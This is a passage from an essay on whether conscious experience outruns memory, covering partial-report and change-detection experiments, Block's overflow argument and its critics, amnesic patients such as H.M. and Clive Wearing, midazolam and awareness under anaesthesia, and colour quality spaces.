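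### A store that lasts for seconds

Landman, Spekreijse and Lamme (2003), in *Large capacity storage of integrated objects before change blindness*, found a surplus that lasted much longer. People saw eight rectangles for half a second, a blank screen for 1.6 seconds, then eight rectangles again. A line pointed to one of them, and people said whether it had turned. They could keep track of about four rectangles when the line appeared only with the second display, but six or seven when it appeared during the blank, even when it appeared 1.5 seconds after the first display had gone.

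The line did not help once the second display had appeared, which suggests that the new rectangles overwrote the old ones. But attending to one remembered rectangle did not erase the memory of the others. When the researchers pointed to the wrong rectangle and then to the right one, people did as well as when they had seen only one pointer.

Sligte, Scholte and Lamme (2008), in *Are There Multiple Visual Short-Term Memory Stores?*, raised the number of rectangles to 32. They estimated how many people had retained with a formula that corrects for guessing:

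K = (share of changes spotted + share of unchanged items judged unchanged − 1) × number of items

Someone who guesses gets half of each kind right and scores zero. Someone who gets 75% of each right with 32 rectangles scores 0.5 × 32 = 16. Block gives the approximate results for the largest display:

| When the cue came | Rectangles retained, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds after the display vanished | Nearly 32 if white on black, about 17 if red on grey |
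| One second after it vanished | About 16 |
| After the second display appeared | A little over 4 |

White shapes on black leave a strong afterimage in a dark room, while red shapes on an equally bright grey leave a weak one. This explains the difference in the top row, which disappeared when a flash of light immediately followed the display. A flash did not affect the memory that people used a second later, but a pattern of irrelevant rectangles reduced it to the level of working memory. Sligte and colleagues concluded that there is a fragile store between sensory memory and working memory, which holds at least twice as much as working memory and lasts at least four seconds if nothing similar comes into view.

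People might have raised their scores artificially by grouping several rectangles into one larger shape. To discourage this, the researchers turned all the other rectangles between the two displays. They found that this precaution itself inflated the difference between the two stores, but only by about 20%. The fragile store also held about twice as much as working memory when the items were letters and digits or astrological symbols, which are hard to group. Other psychologists still doubt that the fragile store is separate. Some dispute its size, and others think the cue protects items within ordinary working memory from interference by the second display.

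### Block's argument

Block uses these experiments to argue for overflow:

1. People who see these displays say that they see all or almost all of the items.
2. The cue experiments support what they say, because people can report or compare almost any item that the experimenter picks out after the display has gone.
3. Working memory, which Block identifies with the global workspace, holds about four items.
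4. So people experience more items than the workspace holds.
5. If experience and the workspace differ in capacity, the brain systems responsible for them must differ at least in part.

Block grants that people could have accessed any one of the items if the cue had picked it, and he does not claim here that anyone had an experience wholly inaccessible to them. But they could not access all the items, because using some of them erases others.

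Victor Lamme, who worked on both rectangle experiments, has a theory that fits this conclusion. Signals from the eye first sweep forward through the visual areas. Later areas then send signals back to earlier ones, and activity circulates between them. Neuroscientists call this recurrent processing. Lamme thinks that people experience something once activity circulates locally, within the visual areas towards the back of the brain. Global workspace theorists think the activity must also spread to frontal and parietal areas. On Lamme's view, activity for dozens of rectangles could circulate locally while activity for only four reaches the workspace.

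Sligte and colleagues cite experiments that disrupted the circulation, for example with masks or magnetic pulses, but spared the forward sweep. People did not become aware of the stimulus. This is good evidence that some circulation is necessary for awareness, which Lamme and his opponents both accept, but it does not show whether local circulation is enough.

### The refrigerator light

In 2001, Dehaene and his colleague Lionel Naccache proposed an explanation of Sperling's result. Information about every letter is in the brain, ready to enter the workspace, but people become conscious of a letter only when they attend to it. Because they find a clear letter wherever they attend, they believe that they were seeing all of them clearly. Similarly, a child might conclude that a refrigerator light never goes out because it is on whenever someone opens the door. Blackmore's students faced the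 same difficulty, because they always found themselves conscious when they asked.

A reading experiment shows that people make mistakes of this general kind. A computer tracked readers' eyes and kept the text normal only from a few letters left of where they were looking to about fifteen letters right of it. It scrambled everything else, but readers believed the whole page was normal.

Block answers that people say they see all the letters even when nobody asks them to report any, so they are not generalising from the few they looked up. He also thinks illusions of judgement usually wear off once people understand them, whereas Sperling's display presumably looks just as full to a supporter of Dehaene. Neither point is decisive. The readers did not have to report the scrambled words to believe they were normal, and a person can understand how the refrigerator light works and still never see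 it off.

Block's best evidence is an experiment by Geoffrey Loftus and colleagues that used no cue. People saw 12 dots and, after a pause, 12 more, which together filled all but one square of a five-by-five grid. They had to find the empty square. In a separate test they rated, from 1 to 4, how far the two sets looked like a single complete grid. Under timings where people found the empty square more often, they also rated the grid as more complete, and the two measures were almost perfectly correlated. So people's judgements of how much they are seeing are not generally worthless. But a person could see a grid as complete without distinctly experiencing each dot, and overflow is a claim about such details.

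The refrigerator-light account explains the partial-report scores just as well as the overflow account does, since both imply that information about the uncued rows was available.

### Only the gist

Another reply accepts that people experience the whole display but denies that they experience all of it in detail. Jackson-Nielsen, Cohen and Pitts (2017) describe a proposal by Michael Cohen, Daniel Dennett and Nancy Kanwisher that people see a few attended items sharply and the rest as a summary. Someone looking at Sperling's grid would experience four particular letters and a crowd of other letter-like things, none of which looked like any particular letter. They would be right to say that they saw letters everywhere.

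Block finds this hard to believe of the rectangles, which stay in plain view for half a second and do not look like vague shapes in the distance. An experiment by Zohar Bronfman and colleagues seems to support him. They coloured the letters in a grid like Sperling's and found that people could judge how varied the colours were in the rows they had not been asked about, with no apparent loss in recalling the letters. Bronfman and colleagues argued that judging variety requires a conscious experience of the individual colours. Emily Ward, Adam Bear and Brian Scholl replied that the brain might work out the variety unconsciously and produce only an experience of "many colours". They asked people to choose among four descriptions of their experience, from no sense of colour to a clear sense of each letter's colour, and most people chose the general ones. They also shuffled the colours among the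 letters in the rows people had not been asked about while people were looking, and nobody noticed, though they judged the variety as well as before.

Although these results seem to favour the gist view, Phillips (2018) points out in *The methodological puzzle of phenomenal consciousness* that overflow theorists would expect them too. On their view, people experience each colour but lose it before it reaches working memory, so they cannot compare it with a later colour or remember having seen it. When asked, they can describe only the variety of colours because nothing else reached working memory.

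The gist reply has since grown stronger in one respect. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* (2026) argues that researchers based the belief in rich experience largely on anecdotal remarks. It cites experiments using Sperling's and Landman's tasks in which people could choose answers describing partial awareness, and they reported partial, generic experiences of the letters and rectangles. This weakens the first step of Block's argument, which relies on what people say they experience. Overflow could still be true, because people give these ratings after the display has gone and may have forgotten some of what they saw. But Block can hardly take their reports at face value when they support him and blame memory when they don't.

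### What the cue changes

The cue might also alter the experience it was meant to sample. Phillips has suggested that Sperling's tone works by postdiction, meaning that people have no settled experience of the grid until the tone arrives and causes them to experience one row in detail. If so, people only ever experience three or four characters at once, rather than nine, and the tone determines which ones.

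This is a real possibility for Sperling's grids, because the tone helps most within about a third of a second, and other postdictive effects last about that long. It is much less plausible for the rectangles. A cue can still help people remember them four seconds after they disappear, which is several times longer than the longest postdictive effects that Herzog and his colleagues have measured, and it would be strange if people had no settled experience of a display for that long. The postdictive account also needs something like gist or the refrigerator light to explain why people say they saw everything when no tone sounds.

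For longer delays, Phillips suggests instead that people never consciously see the uncued rectangles but keep an unconscious trace of them. On this account, when a cue strengthens the trace of one rectangle, the second display looks familiar if that rectangle is the same and slightly odd if it has turned. People can then answer correctly without remembering any experience of the first display. One variant of the experiment, which used pictures of familiar objects, seems to count against this, because people who spotted a change could often pick the original object out of four. Phillips replies that the right picture might feel more familiar than the other three. This is possible, since people name pictures faster a year after seeing them, even when they don't remember them.

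Annelinde Vandenbroucke and colleagues, from Lamme's group, tried to settle the matter by asking people how confident they were. People retained about ten items in the fragile store and just under six in working memory, and their confidence tracked their accuracy about equally well in both cases. The researchers took this as a sign that people were conscious of the items in the fragile store. But people rated their confidence only for the cued item, after the cue had made it available. Phillips compares this inference to concluding that people could detect changes in all the rectangles without a cue, which they can't.

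### Seen and forgotten, or never seen

If overflow occurs, it may not be limited to people who are trying to memorise a display. Psychologists speak of inattentional blindness when people miss something obvious because their attention is elsewhere, as most of the phone users missed the clown on the unicycle. In 1999 the vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe proposed that such people may instead have inattentional amnesia, meaning that they see the clown but forget it at once because they were not attending to it.

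It is hard to test this by asking people sooner, because someone who knows that a question is coming looks out for surprises and notices them. Ward and Scholl (2014), in *Inattentional blindness reflects limitations on perception, not memory*, found a way to make the same people miss things more than once. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Wide awake and seeing nothing*, they told people to respond immediately if anything unexpected appeared. People did so when an event they already knew about reappeared, but of 100 people who had missed the first unexpected event, 13 also missed a later, different one.

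Ward and Scholl concluded that these people had failed to see the event rather than forgotten it. Their result is good evidence against forgetting over several seconds, since nobody had to wait to respond. It cannot rule out forgetting within a fraction of a second, because even an immediate response takes time and depends on noticing. These 13 people were also a minority, and the other 87 noticed the later event, as one would expect of people on the lookout.

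A 2024 virtual-reality experiment, *Using virtual reality to induce multi-trial inattentional blindness*, also tested the forgetting account. People who gave a stimulus the lowest visibility rating identified it 23% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. If they had seen it and were gradually forgetting it, their ratings should have been lower the longer ago it had last appeared, but the delay made no difference. This result also does not rule out an experience that was completely forgotten before the earliest question.

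Other people who deny noticing something may have been aware of it to some degree. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025), people who said they had missed a stimulus still did better than chance when they had to answer questions about its features. The paper suggests that they may have retained some awareness of it, but acknowledges that they might have been using unconscious information, as blindsight patients are usually thought to do. If they were faintly aware of the stimulus but cautious about saying so, then many supposed cases of inattentional blindness involve neither blindness nor amnesia and tell us little about overflow.

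### The methodological puzzle

Almost every experiment on overflow leaves the same two interpretations open, and Block explains why with the example of a patient known as G.K. Because of a brain injury, G.K. can identify an object on his left only if there is nothing on his right. When faces appear on both sides, he says he sees none on the left, yet an area of his brain that responds to faces is almost as active as when he reports seeing one. He may be experiencing a face without having access to the experience, or the activity may not amount to an experience, because it lacks whatever would have let him report it.

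As with colour phi, looking for the brain activity that accompanies experience does not settle the matter. Researchers identify this activity in people who can report their experiences, so it might be the basis of experience alone or of experience and access together. To tell which, they would need an example of experience without access that everyone accepts, which is what they set out to find.

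Measuring experience without asking for a report does not avoid the difficulty. When a person's two eyes receive different images, the person sees first one and then the other, and eye movements and pupil size reveal which. One study subtracted the brain activity recorded when an ordinary image changed on the screen, and found that certain frontal areas responded to the switches only when people had to report them. This result may not show that experience can occur without those areas. Phillips points out that if frontal activity is necessary for any experience, it would be present in both conditions, and the subtraction would remove it.

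Block thinks scientists can settle whether people experience more than working memory holds by looking for the theory that best explains all the evidence together. Scientists already reason in a similar way when they estimate measurement error, which they can only do by taking more measurements, and when they conclude that there is water too far away to observe. Block argues that overflow, the view that experience does exceed working memory, and Lamme's neuroscience fit together so well that they support each other. This fit is some reason to believe in overflow, but workspace theory fits just as well if its proponents describe the same brain activity as "preconscious", meaning ready to become conscious. In 2012 Block bet that researchers would settle within a decade whether experience requires access, but in 2018 Phillips judged that nobody knew how to find out.

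In *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025) propose that we stop treating phenomenal and access consciousness as two kinds of consciousness. On their view, an experience occurs only when information has a form that can feel like something and something in the system has access to it. Experience therefore cannot overflow access, but it can overflow report, because a person may lose information before putting it into words. The proposal would tidy up the terminology, but it makes unaccessed experience impossible by definition, and someone who thinks that G.K. felt something will not accept the definition. Mudrik and colleagues leave open exactly what access requires, so their view does not restrict experience to the four items in working memory.

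### What overflow would show

If Block is right that people experience all the letters, then people can experience things that are not in working memory, and Dehaene is wrong to identify consciousness with what has entered the workspace. Allen and colleagues' claim that awareness matches the contents of a small buffer could be true only as a claim about access. Prinz's theory would be consistent with Block's view because it requires only availability to working memory, but Prinz would have to say that people attend to the whole grid.

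Some philosophers think that experience could be rich without overflowing access. Carruthers argues that the brain can broadcast far more of a scene while the eyes are still supplying it than it can sustain once the scene has gone, and that working memory does only the sustaining. If he is right, a creature could see a whole landscape with nothing in working memory. Steven Gross and Jonathan Flombaum treat working memory as a flexible resource with no fixed number of slots, so it could hold every letter in Sperling's display imprecisely. If they are right, the third step of Block's argument fails, and Sperling's experiment is no evidence about whether experience needs working memory.

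Even a successful overflow argument would not show that experience can occur without any memory. The tone helped Sperling's observers because a trace of every row outlasted the grid. Had the trace vanished with the grid, they would have scored no better with a tone than without one, and there would have been no evidence that they experienced more than working memory holds. The rectangles, too, had to stay in the fragile store until the cue came. So the experiments can separate experience from working memory only when a larger, less stable memory holds the items. They don't show that experience needs that memory, since an item that someone saw but retained no trace of would get the same score as one they never saw. But Lamme's theory gives a reason to think experience needs at least a brief trace, because activity from the first sweep has to last until signals return from later areas.

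## Conscious patients who form no lasting memories

The overflow experiments concern traces that fade within seconds, while severe amnesia affects lasting memory. People who have it can keep something in mind for a few seconds but remember nothing of it an hour later. If experience required lasting memory, they would have stopped having experiences when their amnesia began.

### H.M.

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, from a 27-year-old man with severe epilepsy. The patient was known as H.M. until his death in 2008, when his name, Henry Molaison, became public. The operation greatly reduced his seizures but left him with anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new lasting memories. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*, the 1957 report on his case, describes him doing the same jigsaw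 puzzles day after day without getting better at them. His mother had to tell him where to find the lawnmower, even if he had used it the day before.

*Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome* (Milner, Corkin and Teuber, 1968) describes H.M. 14 years after his operation. He could not say what his job was after six months of doing it. But his IQ had risen from 104 to 118, perhaps because he was having fewer seizures, and he understood jokes that relied on a double meaning. In one test he had to find faces in chaotic patches of black and white and judge each person's sex and age. He got 40 out of 44 right, more than any of eight healthy men of about his age, and finished faster than all of them. However, he could not pick out photographs of faces he had seen two minutes earlier if something had distracted him in between.

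H.M.'s short-term memory seems to have survived. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.* reports that he could keep information in mind for about 30 seconds. *Evolving perspectives of medial temporal memory function* reports that patients with damage to the same region recalled sequences of short words as well as healthy people did after delays of up to 12 seconds. Milner and colleagues describe a masking test in which a disc flashed for a hundredth of a second and a ring followed. Like other people, H.M. missed the disc only when the ring came 60 milliseconds later, so his brain was combining signals over fractions of a second in the usual way.

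Nobody who met H.M. seems to have doubted that he was conscious. He could describe what he was looking at and how he felt. In 1966 he visited his mother in hospital three times in a week, then set off for Boston with the researchers. He had forgotten the visits, but he kept saying that he felt uneasy and wondered if something was wrong with one of his parents. By the next day he no longer felt uneasy.

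H.M.'s amnesia did change his sense of time. During a hospital stay, he rang for the nurse on three nights to ask where he was and how he had got there. He told the researchers that "every day is alone in itself". In Tulving's terms, he had lost much of his autonoetic consciousness, the awareness of himself as someone with a past, but was still aware of the present. The loss was incomplete, because he still remembered his schooldays.

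### Clive Wearing

Clive Wearing, an English musician, lost far more. In 1985, when he was in his mid-forties, a brain infection left him with a memory span of seconds and erased most of his earlier memories. Sacks (2007), in *The Abyss*, reports that twenty years later Wearing could still play Bach, improvise and make rapid puns on car number plates. He talked fluently, mostly about a few favourite subjects, and he greeted his wife Deborah with delight several times in one visit, as if she had just arrived.

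Deborah Wearing told Radiolab (2010) that her husband Clive's diary began when she and others put a notebook by his hospital bed, wrote in it where he was and encouraged him to write things down. He would look at his watch, write the time and record that he was awake for the first time. A minute later he would write the same thing again and add that the last entry should be ignored. Sacks quotes entries from one afternoon, in which Clive was "properly awake" at 2:10, "finally awake" at 2:14 and "completely awake" at 2:35. Clive told his wife that he had not seen, heard or touched anything, and that it was like being dead.

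Wearing's 2:10 entry is a report that he was conscious, written at the time. When he disowned it at 2:14, implying that he had experienced nothing before then, he had no memory of those four minutes, so the earlier entry is much better evidence. He reasoned that he could not have been conscious because he remembered nothing, and his diary contains many examples of that reasoning going wrong. A patient who remembers nothing after sedation and concludes that they must have been unconscious is making the same mistake.

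Other patients have since described something similar. Servais, Gérard and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective experience of 'Stream of Consciousness Impairment' in three patients*, report on two men and a woman with severe amnesia from inflammation of the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. One said it felt as if he had just woken up, another compared it to waking from a three-minute nap, and the third said she felt she was "re-existing" that day. All three were awake and able to talk throughout. Servais and colleagues suggest that the patients' memory no longer linked each conscious moment to the one before, so each new moment seemed like a beginning.

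If that is right, people need memory for experience to *seem* continuous, though not for it to occur. But memory loss may not be enough to explain the feeling of having just woken. Servais and colleagues note that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, who also have profound amnesia, do not typically report it, and that H.M. used a stock phrase about waking from a dream rather than describing sudden awakenings. Sacks adds that most people with amnesia make sensible guesses about what they have forgotten, such as working out from an empty cup that they must have drunk the coffee, whereas Wearing always concluded that he had just come to life.

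Wearing's memory also lasted longer than descriptions of it suggest. Early in his illness, Deborah found him covering and uncovering a chocolate in his palm, amazed that it seemed to be a different chocolate each time. To insist that it had changed, he probably needed at least a trace of having looked before. He also finished his sentences and answered questions, which would have been impossible if he had forgotten the beginning of each sentence before it ended.

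### K.F.

The psychologists Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington described the opposite pattern in 1970. After a brain injury, a man known as K.F. could reliably repeat only one or two digits read to him, while most adults manage seven or eight. His lasting memory and general mental abilities were normal. He did better when he saw the items than when he heard them, which suggests that he had lost a store for speech rather than short-term memory as a whole. His case helped persuade Baddeley and Hitch to divide working memory into separate parts.

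K.F. is a problem for the view that consciousness is the memory store that holds a phone number. On that view, a long spoken sentence should have reached his consciousness only a word or two at a time. He could follow ordinary conversation, but this is weaker evidence against the view than it seems, because listeners can keep the gist of a sentence without keeping its words. Allen and colleagues can explain his case more easily because they think the store for speech sounds lies outside awareness. K.F. could therefore have lost most of that store and kept the buffer they identify with awareness.

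| Case | Memory lost | Memory left | Evidence of experience at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.M. | Nearly all new episodic memory | Sensory and working memory, skills, most older memories | Describing pictures and feelings |
| Clive Wearing | New episodic memory, most older memories and some stored knowledge | A few seconds' memory, language, musical skill | Diary entries and conversation |
| K.F. | Speech held for seconds, beyond one or two items | Visual short-term memory, episodic memory, stored knowledge | Ordinary conversation |
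| People on midazolam | Much new episodic memory while the drug acts | Most working memory, everything learned earlier | Answering questions and rating pain |

### Midazolam and remembered words

Patients like H.M. are rare, and nobody can compare them before and after their memory loss. With midazolam, researchers can test the same person with and without the drug. Vogt, Ibinson and colleagues did this in *Midazolam and Ketamine Produce Distinct Neural Changes* (2021), scanning the brains of 26 healthy adults, 22 of whom had a midazolam session. Participants heard 90 words and pressed a button to say whether each named something alive. After 30 of the words, they received a one-second electric shock to a finger, set beforehand to a pain level of about 7 out of 10. They did the task first on a saline drip and then on midazolam.

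The next day, they heard the old words mixed with an equal number of new ones. For each word they said whether they remembered hearing it in some detail, merely knew that they had heard it, or thought it was new. Counting the old words they claimed to remember would not be enough, because someone who claims to remember everything would get a perfect score. Vogt and colleagues therefore used a measure called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

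d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of old words that a person says they remember, and the false-alarm rate is the share of new words they say they remember. The function z converts each rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who claims to remember 98% of the old words and 98% of the new ones gets a d′ of zero, because they cannot tell old words from new.

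The median d′ for words people remembered in detail was 1.78 with salt water and 0.73 with midazolam. For someone who wrongly remembers one new word in ten, that means remembering about 69% of the old words with salt water and 29% with midazolam. The vaguer sense of having heard a word before was weak under both conditions and did not differ significantly between them.

During the task, however, people on midazolam seemed to feel about as much pain as they did with salt water. Their ratings averaged 6.8 with salt water and between 6.4 and 6.7 in the three rounds with midazolam, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ketamine, an anaesthetic that also relieves pain, lowered the ratings by a median of 1.6 points. People also kept answering, missing fewer than 2% of the words across all sessions.

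People in this experiment rated their pain at the time, whereas Hong and colleagues asked gastroscopy patients in Seoul about discomfort only afterwards. Midazolam does not erase older memories, so people could still compare the shocks with those they had felt earlier. But the memory test covered the words but not the shocks, so the experiment does not show that anyone forgot being in pain. The dose was also low, averaging 1.5 milligrams, and people still remembered some of the words.

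People on midazolam do not notice that their memory is failing. In another experiment, volunteers studied pairs of words and judged how likely they were to remember each pair. Their predictions were as high on midazolam as on a placebo, but they later recalled far fewer of the pairs they had studied on midazolam. This is some evidence that an experience seems the same to a person whether or not their brain will store it. It is not conclusive, because people may base such predictions on how good they think their memory usually is.

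### Asking for a hand squeeze

Patients under general anaesthesia usually cannot answer questions, partly because of how anaesthetists combine drugs. Wang, Deeprose and colleagues (2013), in *Psychology in the operating theatre*, explain that general anaesthesia aims to block pain, produce unconsciousness and relax the muscles so that surgeons can work. Anaesthetists often use a different drug for each aim, so a muscle relaxant can completely paralyse a patient who has had too little of the drug meant to make them unconscious. Research has found that heart rate, blood pressure, sweating and tears are unreliable signs of this, although many anaesthetists believe these signs would alert them.

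The isolated forearm technique leaves such a patient one way to respond:

1. The anaesthetist gives the drugs that should make the patient unconscious.
2. Before giving the muscle relaxant, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one arm. This stops blood, and therefore the relaxant, from reaching that hand.
3. The relaxant paralyses the rest of the body.
4. At regular intervals, the anaesthetist asks the patient to squeeze their fingers.
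5. If the patient squeezes, the anaesthetist can repeat the request to rule out a chance twitch, ask for two squeezes if the patient is in pain, and give more anaesthetic.
6. After the operation, someone asks the patient what they remember.

Researchers use the technique to look for connected consciousness, which is experience of the surroundings rather than dreaming. In an early study, Ian Russell found that 44% of patients on a once-common anaesthetic responded sensibly at some point during the operation. Almost all of them remembered nothing of it afterwards. More recently, Lennertz and colleagues tested young adults under routine anaesthesia in ten countries, and 11% responded, women more often than men. Across 22 studies that used the technique, 34.8% of 1,131 patients responded.

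These figures differ partly because the studies used different drugs at different doses, and the pooled figure mixes older drug combinations with newer ones. Wang and colleagues also note that responses are much more common when the anaesthetic is very light or when doctors are putting a breathing tube into the windpipe, which is very stimulating. Researchers who give commands only at that point will find more responses than those who give the same number once the patient has settled. Repeating the command throughout a long operation also gives each patient more chances to be counted. So no single percentage describes how often people are conscious under general anaesthesia, but even 11% is far more than the share who remember anything.

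| How researchers looked for awareness | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Waited for patients to report a memory | Surgical patients in the UK and Ireland | About 1 in 19,600 |
| Interviewed patients for memories afterwards | Adults having routine surgery | About 1 in 600 |
| Asked for a hand squeeze during anaesthesia | Young adults in ten countries | About 1 in 9 |
| Asked for a hand squeeze during anaesthesia | 22 pooled studies | About 1 in 3 |

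The patients and operations differ from row to row, so the table doesn't allow exact comparisons. Still, the method of asking makes a difference of several thousandfold. In *Reassessing pharmacologic amnesia*, Guo, Cheng and Yi (2026) discuss a trial of 19,768 heart surgery patients, none of whom spontaneously reported having been aware. From earlier estimates for heart surgery, they calculate that about 80 to 300 patients should have remembered being aware. The trial did not interview patients systematically, so they regard the absence of reports as almost uninformative.

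### What a squeeze shows

A squeeze is good evidence that a patient heard the command, understood it and chose the right movement. Experts on the technique have debated whether the patient also experienced anything. In a published exchange with Russell and Wang, Pandit argues that responses range from none at all to moving the hand unprompted to get the anaesthetist's attention. He thinks they correspond to different degrees of unconsciousness. Some patients may be in an in-between state, which he has called dysanaesthesia, partly wakeful but impaired enough for surgery to go ahead.

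One reason to think such a state exists is that a fully conscious person who felt a surgeon cutting them would probably move their hand without being asked. Someone who squeezes on request and otherwise lies still may be in no distress. But people might also lie still because they are confused, or because they do not realise that only one hand can move.

Russell and Wang reply that the types of response are less distinct than Pandit suggests and that the technique prevents more elaborate responses. They think it is safest to treat any response as a sign of consciousness, because an anaesthetist who dismisses a squeeze may leave a patient awake. This is a sensible rule for an operating theatre, where giving a little more anaesthetic usually does less harm than ignoring someone in pain, but it does not show that every patient who squeezes is having an experience. All three agree that the technique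 has a place in clinical practice and research.

Unconscious processing can explain some responses to speech. Wang and colleagues describe studies that played words to patients during surgery. When the patients were later given the beginnings of words, they were more likely to complete them with the words they had been played. These patients were not paralysed and never moved or tried to communicate, so they had probably been unconscious. Following an instruction is much harder, because the patient has to keep it in mind, select an action and carry it out. In Block's terms, the squeeze is strong evidence of access consciousness. Inferring experience from it seems as reasonable as it was for the Seoul patients who repeated an address, unless there is a special reason to think anaesthetics separate access consciousness from experience.

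The lack of a squeeze is weaker evidence, because a person can be unable to respond and still have experiences. Kordas (2026), in *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, cites an experiment in which people became unresponsive on ketamine and later described vivid experiences. People made equally unresponsive by propofol or xenon did not. The forearm studies, by contrast, found responses that patients later forgot. Kordas concludes that neither a missing response nor a missing memory can directly establish that a person had no experience.

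In another review, *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*, Chauhan and Khan (2026) distinguish responsiveness, connection to the surroundings and experience. They warn that standard brain monitors can be misleading with ketamine because it does not slow brain activity the way most anaesthetics do. In a review from the same year, Guo and colleagues similarly distinguish experience from memory. On their account, a drug can reduce the number of patients who remember surgery without reducing the number who are conscious during it.

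### Pain that nobody will remember

Doctors have long given patients benzodiazepines, such as midazolam, partly so that anyone who wakes during surgery will forget it. Dennett imagined giving patients an amnestic, a drug that prevents or erases memories, instead of an anaesthetic. The surgeon would paralyse the patient, who would feel every cut but afterwards remember nothing and be as cheerful as someone who had been unconscious. Most people would be horrified to learn that this had happened to them.

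Doctors give morphine to people who are about to die, even though those people will never look back on their last hour. The obvious explanation is that pain is bad while it is happening. This counts against defending the surgeon with the saying that Stewart rejected, that unremembered pain does no harm. The surgeon's patient will have no nightmares and no dread of the next operation, but that would be a reasonable defense only if memories were the only thing that made pain bad.

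Wearing's life makes it even harder to believe that only remembered experiences matter. He forgot almost everything that happened to him after 1985 within minutes, including years of despair. If forgotten experiences didn't matter, the only reason to comfort him would have been to spare his wife, Deborah, and the staff. Deborah's visits would have been pointless too, however happy he was to see her.

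People care much less about forgotten pain once it is over. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined waking in hospital, unsure whether he had already had a ten-hour operation or was about to have a one-hour one. Either operation would be done without anaesthetic, and the doctors would make him forget it afterwards. He would hope that he had already had the ten-hour operation. But this preference shows only that people would rather have pain behind them than ahead of them. He would still believe that the ten hours had been awful, and someone planning the operations should choose the single hour.

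Patients who remember being awake in surgery can develop post-traumatic stress. Early studies found it in 30% to 70% of these patients, although Guo and colleagues report that more recent studies, which interviewed patients systematically, found much lower rates. If pain is unavoidable, preventing the memory of it may therefore be kind. But forgetting may not prevent every after-effect. Wang and colleagues describe patients who developed psychological problems after surgery they did not remember, and whose records often suggested that they had received too little anaesthetic. This evidence is weak because researchers looked into these cases only after the patients became unwell.

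An amnestic is therefore a poor substitute for pain relief. Guo and colleagues point out that benzodiazepines do not relieve pain, so a patient can have a distressing experience and be unable to recall or report it. The ratings that volunteers on midazolam gave to electric shocks suggest the same. Sedation can still be a good choice for a short, uncomfortable examination, because it reduces anxiety, and people may reasonably prefer it to a general anaesthetic. But patients should know beforehand that they may feel pain and forget it, because agreeing to "be asleep" is not consent to that. Wang and colleagues say that many people who forget such a procedure imagine that they were unconscious.

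### What amnesia can rule out

The Seoul patients give good reason to doubt that experience requires lasting memory. H.M. and Wearing give much stronger reason, because they kept describing what they saw and felt for years while storing almost none of it.

A defender might weaken the requirement so that an experience only has to enter the system that forms lasting memories, not be stored by it. Midazolam does not refute this, because the system is still there and partly working. H.M. is a better test because he had lost much of the tissue. Servais and colleagues discuss one such theory by McComas, who thinks consciousness is a changing series of short-term memories that the hippocampus generates. On that theory, H.M. should have been barely conscious, yet he beat healthy men at finding faces in a puzzle. McComas could reply that the surgeon left some of the hippocampus in place, as later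 scans showed. It would still be surprising if the remnant could support normal perception but almost no new lasting memories.

These cases are weaker evidence against the theory of Budson and colleagues, in which the memory system extends across the cortex, and against theories that say consciousness requires only a moment's retention. H.M. could hold something in mind for 30 seconds, and midazolam leaves most of working memory intact. K.F. had lost much of one short-term store but not the others.

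No patient could easily fill this gap, because someone who retained nothing for even a second could neither follow a question nor answer one.

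## Whether stored knowledge gives experience its quality

People with severe amnesia keep much of what they learned before its onset. H.M. could judge a stranger's age from a face, and Clive Wearing could play Bach. Their cases leave open whether experience depends on knowledge that someone acquired years ago and uses without recalling it.

The quality of some experiences clearly depends on stored knowledge. Cherries and red marbles look alike, and LeDoux points out in *How does the non-conscious become conscious?* (2020) that nobody is born knowing that one is a fruit and the other is for playing games. But someone who had never come across either would still see two small, round, red things. Knowing what a cherry is changes what the experience is like, but the example doesn't show that there would be no experience without that knowledge.

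LeDoux and Lau (2020) argue in *Seeing consciousness through the lens of memory* that memory is involved even in seeing the colour of an apple. If they are right, seeing red depends on lasting, implicit memory.

### Scarlet, crimson and blue

Someone describing red to a person who has never seen it will probably fall back on comparisons. Red is a bit like orange, less like purple and nothing like green. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, who developed the idea with LeDoux, Matthias Michel and Stephen Fleming, thinks that a complete and precise set of such comparisons would fully describe what seeing red is like. They call the resulting map a mental quality space. The philosopher David Rosenthal describes a way to draw one in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities* (2025):

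1. Show someone two patches of colour and reduce the difference until they can only just tell the patches apart. Psychologists call this a just noticeable difference.
2. Move outwards from each patch in steps of this size. The map ends where the next step would be something the person can't see at all, such as infrared light.
3. Count the steps between any two colours and treat the number as the distance between them.
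4. Arrange all the colours so that the distances fit.

With invented numbers for three colours, the distances might look like this:

| | Scarlet | Crimson | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet | 0 | 6 | 60 |
| Crimson | 6 | 0 | 56 |
| Blue | 60 | 56 | 0 |

Three dots can be placed at these distances in only one way, apart from turning the paper round or flipping it over. Scarlet and crimson end up side by side, with blue far away. On Lau's view, what it is like to see scarlet is given by its position relative to every other colour, such as 6 steps from crimson and 60 from blue. The definition isn't circular, because the person only has to tell colour patches apart, not say how scarlet looks.

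Rosenthal says nobody would build a map one step at a time, because it would take far too long. In practice, researchers ask people to pick the odd one out of three colours or to rate how similar two colours are, and a computer works out the distances. Lau's full map also covers sounds, smells and touch. A troubled face might seem more like thunder than a gentle stroke on the hand, and Lau thinks this is part of what it is like to see that face.

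### How neurons could hold the map

People who see scarlet don't recall crimson and blue to compare with it. Lau and his colleagues think the brain doesn't need to make this comparison, because of two features of how sensory areas represent colour.

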